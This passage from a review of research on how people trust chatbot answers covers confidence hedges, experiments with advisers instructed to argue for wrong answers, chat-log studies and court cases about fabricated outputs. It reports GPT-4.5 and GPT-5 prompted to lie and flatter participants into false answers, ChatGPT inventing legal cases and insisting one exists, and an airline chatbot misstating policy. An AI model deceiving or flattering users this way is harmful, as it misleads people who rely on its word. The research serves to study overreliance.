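People also disagree about what the labels mean. In interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29, Warren and colleagues found that people variously took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A user who thinks 85% means "verified" will check less than one who thinks it means a 15% chance of error, so even an accurate number could mislead some users.

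This is a risk even for more detailed displays. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared markings of uncertainty on individual words, on the relations an answer asserts between things, and on the answer as a whole. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at catching its errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links, search the web less, and report relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. In Kim and colleagues' experiment a hedge prompted people to look elsewhere, but here people seem to have relied on the display instead.

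### When a hedge informs

These results are easier to reconcile if one asks what a user should do with a hedge. Suppose that checking an answer costs her $c$ in time and trouble, that acting on a wrong answer costs her $L$, and that checking would reveal the truth. If she doesn't check, her expected loss is the probability of error times $L$, so she should check when

$$P(\text{wrong}) > \frac{c}{L}$$

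A hedge helps a user decide which answers to check if hedged answers are above this threshold and plain ones are below it. If both are on the same side, she should treat them alike, even if the hedges are honest.

The calibrated Marvin game is the ideal case, because hedged answers were always wrong and the others were always right. Its scoring made an answer worth accepting if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Under the same scoring, answers with strengtheners from the real models in Zhou and colleagues' audit would only just have been worth accepting, since nearly half of them were wrong. In the puzzle study, 69% of the moves that the model hedged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges would have been little help in deciding which moves to accept at any sensible threshold.

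Kim and colleagues' hedges were random, so they couldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But half of the assistant's answers were wrong, and people checked far too little, since anyone who cares about a medical question should check an answer with even a small chance of being wrong. A hedge that lowered their trust across the board therefore helped, wherever it appeared. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the same random hedges would mostly send people to check good answers, and people would probably learn to ignore them.

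Stakes matter as much as accuracy. For a drug dose, $c/L$ is so small that a user should check a plain answer as well as a hedged one, and a hedge is useful only as a reminder. For a crossword, $c/L$ may be so large that checking is never worthwhile. Warren and colleagues' participants seem to have had some sense of this. They rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others whatever the indicator showed, and in the accompanying survey, 79% called it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health.

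Hedges therefore help users most between these extremes, on questions where a mistake matters somewhat and the assistant is right often enough that nobody would check everything. On these questions, the hedges have to track the assistant's errors closely. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, in which the wording followed the model's probabilities, suggests that some models can identify their likely errors well enough to do this for trivia and exam questions. GPT-4.1 could not do so for the puzzle. An assistant can hedge well in one subject and almost at random in another, and the words "I'm not sure" don't show the user whether the hedge is reliable.

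## Experiments that separate trust in the source from the reasons given

Marvin never gave reasons for its answers, so players could judge it only by its tone and record. People who read GPT-3.5's explanations saw its reasons, but nobody told them whether its earlier answers had been right. Neither experiment can show whether people who believe an assistant are trusting the source or following its reasons.

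### What an experiment has to vary

To separate trust in the source from the effect of the reasons given, an experimenter has to vary the adviser's known record, the presence of arguments and the truth of the claim, one at a time. Suppose people disagree with an adviser on a question with two possible answers, and the experimenter counts how many switch to the adviser's answer. How that number changes with each factor should depend on why people switch.

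| People switch because they | Does a bare answer work as well as an argued one? | Does a known record matter? | Do true answers win more often than false ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| take anyone's word | Yes | No | No |
| take the word of a proven source | Yes | Yes | No |
| weigh the reasons well | No | No | Yes |
| are swayed by how an argument sounds | No | No | No |

Real people probably do some of each. In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of an adviser's record from the effect of its answers being true, because an adviser with a good record has mostly given true answers. People who follow it more than a bad adviser may be responding to either. One solution is to let the adviser build its record over several questions, then test people on a further question where the adviser's accuracy doesn't depend on its record.

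*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with this design. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants got about half the questions right, as they would by guessing.

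A participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change her answer after each conversation. The first four conversations established the adviser's record. In some groups it argued for the right answer every time, in some half the time, and in some never. In every group it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with her, and the main outcome was the share of participants who switched to its answer.

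The adviser in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it that its only goal was to get the participant to choose an assigned answer, instructed it to build rapport, and permitted it to lie. Participants had agreed to some deception, and their instructions warned them that the adviser might not always be correct.

So the adviser's errors were not honest mistakes. Klenk would call such an adviser manipulative, since the prompt made it irrelevant whether its methods revealed good reasons. The experiments can show how far a fluent assistant can sway people, but not how often an ordinary chatbot misleads its users, because the same model could have answered the questions correctly if nobody had told it what to argue.

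### What a known record does

In the first experiment, 123 students learned after each conversation which answer was right. The last question was one they had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Of those whose adviser had been right all four times, 95% switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those whose adviser had been right half the time and 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong.

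The record clearly mattered, but 61% is a lot for an adviser that has just been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% of such unsure people would have switched by chance. On a question with two options, a source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since you can pick the other answer, which here was the one the participant already had. Participants relied on the adviser even though they had noticed the problem. Asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

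The second experiment was the same, except that nobody told the 128 participants which answers were right. The always-right adviser now persuaded 90%, the half-right one 88% and the always-wrong one 89%.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The adviser had a much harder task on the last question, always arguing for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Half the participants had conversations as before. The others saw only a message such as "The correct answer is: Day 5", with no argument and no chance to reply. The eight groups had between 39 and 61 people.

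| Share who gave up a correct answer | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people who switched to an adviser with a perfect record were mistaken but not foolish. They had just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the adviser had been right about all four. A simple rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance that a source with $k$ right answers out of $n$ will be right next time as

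$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

That gives 5/6, or about 83%, after four right answers, and 1/6, or about 17%, after four wrong ones. If the participant now treats her own answer as a coin toss, these are also the chances that the adviser is right when they disagree. She should switch in the first case and keep her answer in the second, as most people did. The 21% who followed the always-wrong adviser are harder to defend, but they were about ten people, and the figure is not quite significantly above chance (p = 0.067).

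Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong adviser did slightly better than the always-right one, 48% against 38%. This gap could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people preferred the bad adviser.

The design helps to explain this result, because both the always-right and the always-wrong adviser supported two answers that the participant had given confidently and disputed two others. Participants got no feedback, so they could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments. The comparison therefore tests whether people can learn how reliable a source is from the reasons it gives, and over four short conversations they didn't.

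They did take the arguments into account, however. In the early conversations without feedback, the adviser won 81% of its disagreements when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Many people resisted individual false arguments but still trusted the same adviser on the last question as much as everyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That seems a fair reading, because disagreeing with an adviser feels much the same whether the person or the adviser is right.

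This weakens the view that users will learn from experience which chatbots to trust, because most users, like the groups without feedback, seldom find out about errors.

### A bare answer against a conversation

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people and bare answers persuaded 17%. This is evidence both for and against the charge that chatbots exploit trust in testimony.

This result counts against the charge that chatbots exploit trust in testimony, because a bare answer is the clearest case of asking people to take one's word for something. When given only the message, more than four in five people kept their own answer. If people believed whatever an assistant told them, the message alone would have worked as well as the conversation. The conversation was a good deal more persuasive, and the most obvious thing it added was arguments.

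The 17% comes from a severe test, though, since these people were almost certain of a correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Mauritania doesn't already have an answer. The Marvin players, who mostly didn't know the answers either, relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues did not test bare answers on questions that people were unsure about, which would be the comparison closest to ordinary use.

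The instructions also differed. They described the bare answer as "a hint from an experimental AI assistant" but the conversation partner as "an advisor". The word "experimental" may explain some of the gap.

The same finding does not show that users follow good reasons, because everyone who switched on the last question gave up a true belief for a false one. The arguments persuaded them without being good. A second language model that labelled the transcripts found false statements in 94% of the conversations in which an AI adviser argued for a wrong answer.

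Arguments also don't replace trust in the source as fully as the design assumes, because their premises are often testimony. One question is whether the Earth would be smoother or rougher than a billiard ball if both were the same size. The adviser, arguing for the true answer, several times stated that Mount Everest would stand about 0.15 mm tall on a ball 57 mm wide, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. A participant could follow the reasoning from that number, but she had only the adviser's word for the number itself. A participant persuaded this way would have reached a true belief by reasoning correctly from a false premise she took on trust.

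A conversation also contains more than arguments. Of the tactics that the researchers labelled, flattery was most consistently linked with success. When the adviser's first message complimented the participant, the odds that she eventually agreed were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how she had opened the conversation. The flattery was not randomly assigned, so this link may partly reflect participants who were easy to get along with. An experiment to settle what the conversation added would need a friendly adviser that chats, compliments the participant and states its answer, but never argues for it.

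Feedback on the record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversations (67% against 21%) and about five for bare answers (25% against 6%), a difference between ratios that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues infer that people learned how far they could rely on the adviser's answer as a cue, and that conversation had a further persuasive effect. The first part fits reductionism about testimony, since people believed a bare statement more readily when they had evidence that its source was usually right.

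### The same words from a different source

If people respond to the source as well as to the reasons, their reliance should change when the source changes and the words stay the same. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, tested this with the simplest form of the Marvin game, in which players see only the opening of a reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and so have no reasons to weigh. They ran three experiments, with 50 people each, that changed something about the agent or the subject.

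In one experiment, players met two agents that used the same moderately confident phrases. Apart from those phrases, one agent spoke with complete certainty and the other hedged. Players relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the hedging agent used them, and the gap was 20 points for "I'm pretty sure it's...". A listener who knows the speaker's habits should respond this way, as with hedges in Japanese.

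But the players thought better of the confident agent. They rated it 3.35 out of 5 for competence and the hedging agent 2.45, and 74% were willing to work with it again, compared with 40% for the hedging agent. A company that chose between the two based on which one users liked would pick the confident agent, although neither had proved more accurate.

Reliance also varied with the subject of the question. In mathematics, players relied on certain-sounding replies 90% of the time and on hedged replies 15% of the time. In law, the figures were 83% and 7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. If so, players would be applying the track record of pocket calculators to a different machine. The experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because it gave players no answers to check.

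Greetings had a much smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. Adding phrases such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% on average but raised reliance by less than 2%. The headline finding, that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent, comes from comparing players who formed different opinions of the same agent, so it may only show that people who think well of an assistant use it more.

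### When the adviser is a person

Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online for their fourth experiment, which tested whether any of this is specific to machines. Some discussed the questions with GPT-5 and some with another participant. The researchers had told both GPT-5 and the human advisors to defend an assigned answer. The instructions called both "an advisor", and everyone received feedback.

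Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser and participant disagreed on the first question, before the adviser had any track record, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 50% of the time.

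The paper's summary describes this as people trusting AI advisers more than human ones. Another explanation is that GPT-5 argued better. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had done no better than chance on the questions, and in about half their conversations they had to defend an answer they had rejected. When defending the truth, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. For example, one told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long.

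About half the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they were hardly more likely to be persuaded than those who guessed correctly (51% against 47%). This is direct evidence against a simple preference for machines, and what people believed about the source seems to have mattered little here. A fair test of the source would have people and GPT-5 deliver identical messages.

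A good record made GPT-5 more persuasive but did not help human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants when it had always been right and 55% when it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. Human advisers with perfect records had often given bad reasons for their correct answers, and Jones and colleagues suggest that these explanations cancelled the credit the advisers would otherwise have earned. If so, participants were judging the reasons as well as the record, and an adviser needed a good record and good reasons to convince them.

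Participants also trusted advisers from the start. GPT-5 was about as persuasive in the first conversation as after a run of four right answers, and its influence fell only when it had made mistakes. That looks like Burge's default entitlement, which lasts until something counts against the speaker. But most adults in 2025 had already used chatbots, and a reductionist could say that their trust rested on that experience. A better test would use a chatbot that people had never heard of and questions unlike any they had asked a chatbot before.

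### Where truth has an advantage

If people weigh reasons well, an adviser should win more often when defending a true answer than a false one. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling 677 conversations, from all four experiments, in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its record didn't determine whether it was right. The adviser won 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false.

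Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident to begin with. The advantage was about one percentage point for participants who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confident people were hard to talk out of a correct answer but still fairly easy to talk out of a wrong one. So people can use what they know to resist a false argument, but they have little protection on subjects they know little about, which are the ones they are most likely to ask a chatbot about.

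Truth had no advantage in messages without arguments. Without feedback, false hints won 32% of disagreements and true ones 25%. The advantage appeared only when the adviser had to argue, which suggests that some falsehoods are hard to defend at length. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. GPT-4.5 was told never to give up its position, but it conceded in 54% of conversations when it had to argue for day 5. When the researchers excluded conversations in which the adviser conceded, truth's overall advantage shrank and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so this protection against falsehoods may weaken as models get better at following instructions.

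*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) adds evidence that people notice when an argument fails. The researchers gave 308 people answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of which were wrong. They separately varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Participants never learned whether Theta was right, so they had no track record to judge it by. As in the experiments on length, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

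Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The contradictions occurred naturally, since the researchers had taken the explanations from real systems. In an earlier round of interviews for the same paper, for example, ChatGPT's output included the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted twice. People relied on the contradictory explanations less than on consistent ones, and less than on wrong answers with no explanation. This suggests that readers look at the reasons, though there were only three such explanations and the questions behind them may have differed in other ways.

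One would expect laypeople to be able to check an explanation for contradictions, since this takes no knowledge of the subject. But the check misses explanations that are consistent and wrong, and passing it may make them more convincing.

Links to sources were more helpful. They raised reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and lowered reliance on wrong ones. Participants were told not to search the web themselves, so the links were their only way to consult anyone other than Theta. Providing links fits Hinchman's example of the speaker who tells you to look in Diogenes Laertius instead of taking her word for it. How well links work depends on whether people open them and what they find there. In the interviews, one participant lost confidence in an answer because some of its links didn't open or led to irrelevant pages.

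### Users who objected and gave in

Jones and colleagues' participants only answered quiz questions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people more ordinary tasks and a GPT-4-based assistant that the researchers had seeded with errors. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers told the assistant to defend its errors if challenged. They measured overreliance by how many errors remained in the finished work or, for the ranking, by how much worse people did with the assistant than without it.

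A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, pause and paste. Liu and colleagues cut these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, had a program group similar stretches, and looked for groups that came mostly from people who had relied heavily on the assistant or mostly from people who had relied on it lightly. On the travel task, those who relied heavily copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the result. Those who relied lightly pasted one to three times a minute and edited what they pasted. They also tended to read the task before turning to the assistant.

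The behavior most relevant to trust and reasons appeared in the ranking task, among nine people who ended up relying heavily on the assistant. They paused for a long time, then typed, deleted and retyped a question to it. The assistant had been recommending matches, and one person raised a good objection: "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported discussing their disagreements with the assistant and wrote that "it convinced me".

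These people doubted the answer and asked for reasons, but received false ones. Asking a source to justify itself tests its fluency more than its reliability when all the reasons come from that source. In the interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain how confident you are in the answer". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

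The seeded assistant is a harsher test than most users will face, because a real chatbot may correct itself when someone points out that the moon has no air. Nine participants are too few to show how common this behaviour is, and Liu and colleagues inferred much of what the participants were thinking from pauses and keystrokes. They had no comparison group with an accurate assistant, so they can't say whether the same habits would have been harmless with one.

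Copying is harder to interpret than giving in, because a person can rely on the assistant without trusting it. Someone who pastes a paragraph about Copenhagen with two minutes left may not believe any of it. The article task shows this most clearly. Participants had the full text and could have found an error in the summary by reading 700 words, so leaving one in is better evidence of haste than of trust in the assistant's word.

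## Records of real conversations and court cases

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study planned a hypothetical trip. Two collections of real conversations show how people respond when the questions are their own. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT and other chatbots made public, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users opted to share. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) drew 489,283 pairs from these collections, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from 98,007 English conversations, the latest from October 2025.

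### How people reply to an answer

A language model labelled every reply. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that, according to an agency's official notice, applications close on Friday. If she writes "Where does it say that?", she is checking. Checking means asking for a source, grounds or confirmation without offering a rival answer. If she writes "The notice says Monday", she is challenging, whether or not she is right. If she asks which documents to send, she is accepting, even if she never says that she agrees. A message that both checks and challenges counts as a challenge. Biswas and Lin excluded pairs in which the answer made no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it, which left 368,644 pairs.

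Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and carried on after the rest. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such pairs, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, and 5.2% of those about writing. A user who runs a suggested command learns at once if it fails, which may explain the figure for technical help but not the one for information searches.

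Wording that invokes research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and an explicit link in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The search for such wording was crude, and when a person checked about 20 of the flagged answers, only two thirds invoked an authority. That would lower the share to about 21% and the ratio to 16 to 1. Answers that mentioned a study were hardly more likely to include a link than those that didn't. The phrase "research suggests" implies that there is evidence, but the user can't inspect it if the answer names no study.

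Biswas and Lin also estimated how a feature of an answer changes the number of users who check the answer, and the number who challenge it, per user who accepts it. They adjusted for factors including the topic, the model and the length of the answer. A value of 1.10 means that if 10 users check for every 100 who accept an answer without the feature, 11 check for every 100 who accept an answer with it.

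| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Strengthener | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal of part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Only hedges had a statistically clear tilt towards checking over challenging. The tilt was small, at 6%, but reached 26% in conversations about technical help. Strengtheners were associated with slightly more challenges and about as many checks, since the 0.96 could easily be chance. But in separate analyses of each model, strengtheners were associated with less questioning in six of 11 models and with more in none. These records therefore don't show whether an assured tone discourages questions. They could hardly do so, because most of the answers without strengtheners were presumably plain statements,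 which people also take as confident.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript doesn't show whether a user believed an answer or checked it elsewhere. Someone who writes "thanks, now draft the email" may doubt the answer and simply want the email. If a user looks up a deadline the chatbot gave and finds that it was right, she carries on and is labelled "accepting". Her check shows up in the data only if she finds an error and returns to correct it, which counts as a challenge.

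Each pair must also include a reply from the user. The sample therefore leaves out someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania, reads "It's Nouakchott" and closes the window, even though she may be the clearest case of a user who takes a chatbot's word.

Nobody established whether the answers were true, so it is unclear whether the 28.7% that users questioned was too few or too many. If nine in ten were right, users questioned far more than they needed to, though they may still have missed the wrong ones.

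The 1.33% figure for links is a minimum because users may have seen sources on screen that the exported conversations did not preserve. Unlike exports from Perplexity, a search service that shows its sources beside the answer, exports from ChatGPT and Gemini have no field for sources. Even for Perplexity, 39.8% of the answers worded like citations had no source in the record.

The labels contain errors. A reviewer who couldn't see the model's labels examined 200 examples of each kind and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. The reviewer agreed with only 81% of the "accepting" labels, which matters more because they cover most of the data. If the audit's rates, including 92% for the pairs set aside, hold for the whole collection, the true share of answers that users questioned could be between about 29% and 44%. Nobody has tested whether a second reviewer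 would agree with the first.

The checking counted in these records is also weak, because the user asks the same chatbot again. A New York lawyer did this in the best-known court case about ChatGPT.

### Mata v. Avianca

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, federal judge Castel (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued Avianca, saying that a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. The airline replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before.

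Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue his side, then to provide case law, and then to provide more cases. Judge Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up." One invented case, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was attributed to three real judges and had a docket number and a citation. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz looked for the full text and couldn't find it, but he didn't disclose this when his firm sent the court excerpts in April 2023.

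Schwartz testified that he took ChatGPT for a kind of super search engine and assumed it was finding the cases somewhere. If that is true, he thought he was reading the words of judges, and wasn't trusting ChatGPT as he would a knowledgeable friend. His mistake resembles that of someone who acts on a forged letter, and the form of a legal citation probably misled him more than any tone of certainty.

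At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. His first affidavit implied that this answer had reassured him. His second said he asked after the court's order of May 4, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Judge Castel held the change of story against him. A transcript would look the same on either account, and Biswas and Lin's rules would label the question "checking" in both.

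Peter LoDuca, Schwartz's colleague of more than 25 years, relied on him and signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. This was ordinary trust in testimony, based on a longer record than any chatbot has. Castel still found bad faith, because a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry, and LoDuca had made none.

A lawyer vouches to the court for what he files, whatever his source. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and had no reason to ask whether OpenAI vouched for anything to Schwartz. The case is also weaker evidence about honest overreliance than its fame suggests. Much of the bad faith lay in what Schwartz and his colleague did after the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, and Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the two had owned up then.

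### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Rivers (2024), who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, took a much kinder view of someone who had relied on a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

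The chatbot's answer linked to the page that set out this policy, which contradicted the answer. In Kim and colleagues' laboratory work, links helped people reject wrong answers. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on its site. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had telephoned an agent to ask how large the discount would be, and there was no evidence that the agent had mentioned when to apply.

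The airline also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. He awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. On the assurance view of testimony, the airline owed Moffatt an answer when the assurance failed, even though nobody there had intended to give that assurance.

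Negligent misrepresentation resembles Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness, since neither requires an intention to deceive. But Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care that the statement was accurate, while Klenk asks whether the influencer cared about showing people reasons. If the chatbot had guessed the policy correctly, Klenk might still object, but Moffatt would have had no claim.

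The ruling has limited reach because small-claims decisions carry little weight as precedents and the chatbot may have been much simpler than a large language model. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program it was, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

### Rulings from 2026

Courts in several countries have since considered who is responsible for what a chatbot says. In June 2026 a German court issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, people who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, got a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices.

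*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check for themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* adds that, according to the judges, the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if people had to verify every statement. This bears directly on the notice under the text box, because a company that offers to save people the trouble of looking things up can't easily defend itself by saying they should have checked. Google says that the ruling isn't final. The injured parties were publishers who said the summaries defamed them, so the court didn't have to find that any particular reader had been misled.

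A second German ruling is closer to Moffatt's case. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 judgment in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop after its chatbot credited the two managing directors with specialist titles they didn't hold. That judgment wasn't final either when he wrote.

In a Chinese case, a Mr Liang asked a developer's AI about a university in June 2025, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. When he objected, it stood by the answer and promised compensation. Li (2026), in *Can you sue AI for lying?*, reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court treated AI output as a service, not as a product with independent liability, and concludes that the answer to the title's question is no.

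The airline's and the clinic's chatbots described their owners' businesses, which the owners could be expected to know about, whereas Liang's developer had no special knowledge of the university. This matches the intuition that a shopkeeper can vouch for her assistant's prices more readily than a company can vouch for answers on every subject. The Google ruling fits less neatly because the summary concerned somebody else's business. But it protected the people the summary described, while Liang complained as the person who had asked. The cases also arose under different laws, and three of them are too few to count as a trend.

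### What people say and what they do

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on systems like Air Canada's chatbot, which users reasonably take to speak for an organisation. It separates reliance on an answer from skepticism, the recognition that the answer may need checking, and from verification, the attempt to check it, which can fail. Studies often treat the three as one. Schwartz's case shows why the distinction is useful. He tried to verify Varghese and found no such case, which should have ruled out using it, but the firm relied on it anyway.

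Of the 18 studies in the main comparison, two examined skepticism, six examined verification, and all examined reliance. Many researchers therefore infer from a change in the final decision that a warning made people doubt, or that doubt made them check. Field studies of real advisers are rare.

Research gives companies little reason to rely on general warnings. In a randomised trial that Blanchard and colleagues cite, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice no differently from students who didn't. In another study, a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

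Blanchard and colleagues conclude from the legal cases that posting a disclaimer gives an organisation only limited protection. Moffatt's case is weak support for this, because Air Canada relied on correct information elsewhere on its website and on contract terms it never put in evidence. Rivers left open whether a proper contractual defence would have helped. The Google ruling is better support, because the court rejected the argument that users generally know AI makes mistakes.

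They also point out that the organisation that posts the disclaimer usually advertises the product too. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence. A user who has read such an advertisement has a company's assurance about the product, even if a disclaimer under the text box qualifies it.

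Even professionals don't always stop making a mistake once it is well known. By May 2026, three years after Schwartz became notorious, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide that involved material invented by AI. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly in the same period, so the error rate is unknown.

Survey evidence on whether people check chatbot answers is mostly indirect. Nearly half of American adults now use AI chatbots, according to a survey that Tech Newsday reported in June 2026, but usage figures don't measure trust. In a survey of knowledge workers cited by Blanchard and colleagues, people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. These are associations between self-reports. The first could mean that trust in AI makes people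 careless, or that people use AI with more confidence on tasks that need little thought.

People's accounts of their own chatbot use aren't always good evidence. Schwartz swore that ChatGPT had "supplemented" his research, but admitted at the hearing that it had been his research. He had a motive to understate his reliance on it, though people without such a motive can also misjudge how well a tool served them. In an experiment on shopping for cars, participants reported a more satisfying experience with an AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

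Most people in Warren and colleagues' survey wanted to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health. Yet users in ShareChat and WildChat were only about 10% more likely to check an answer, rather than accept it, when it was hedged. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the survey question was about health while the conversations covered all kinds of topics. Users can also heed a hedge without mentioning it to the chatbot. For example, the extra web searches that hedges prompted in Kim and colleagues' experiment would not appear in a chat transcript.

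To compare what people say with what they do, researchers would have to record both the browser and the chat, as Liu and colleagues did, while users pursue their own questions.
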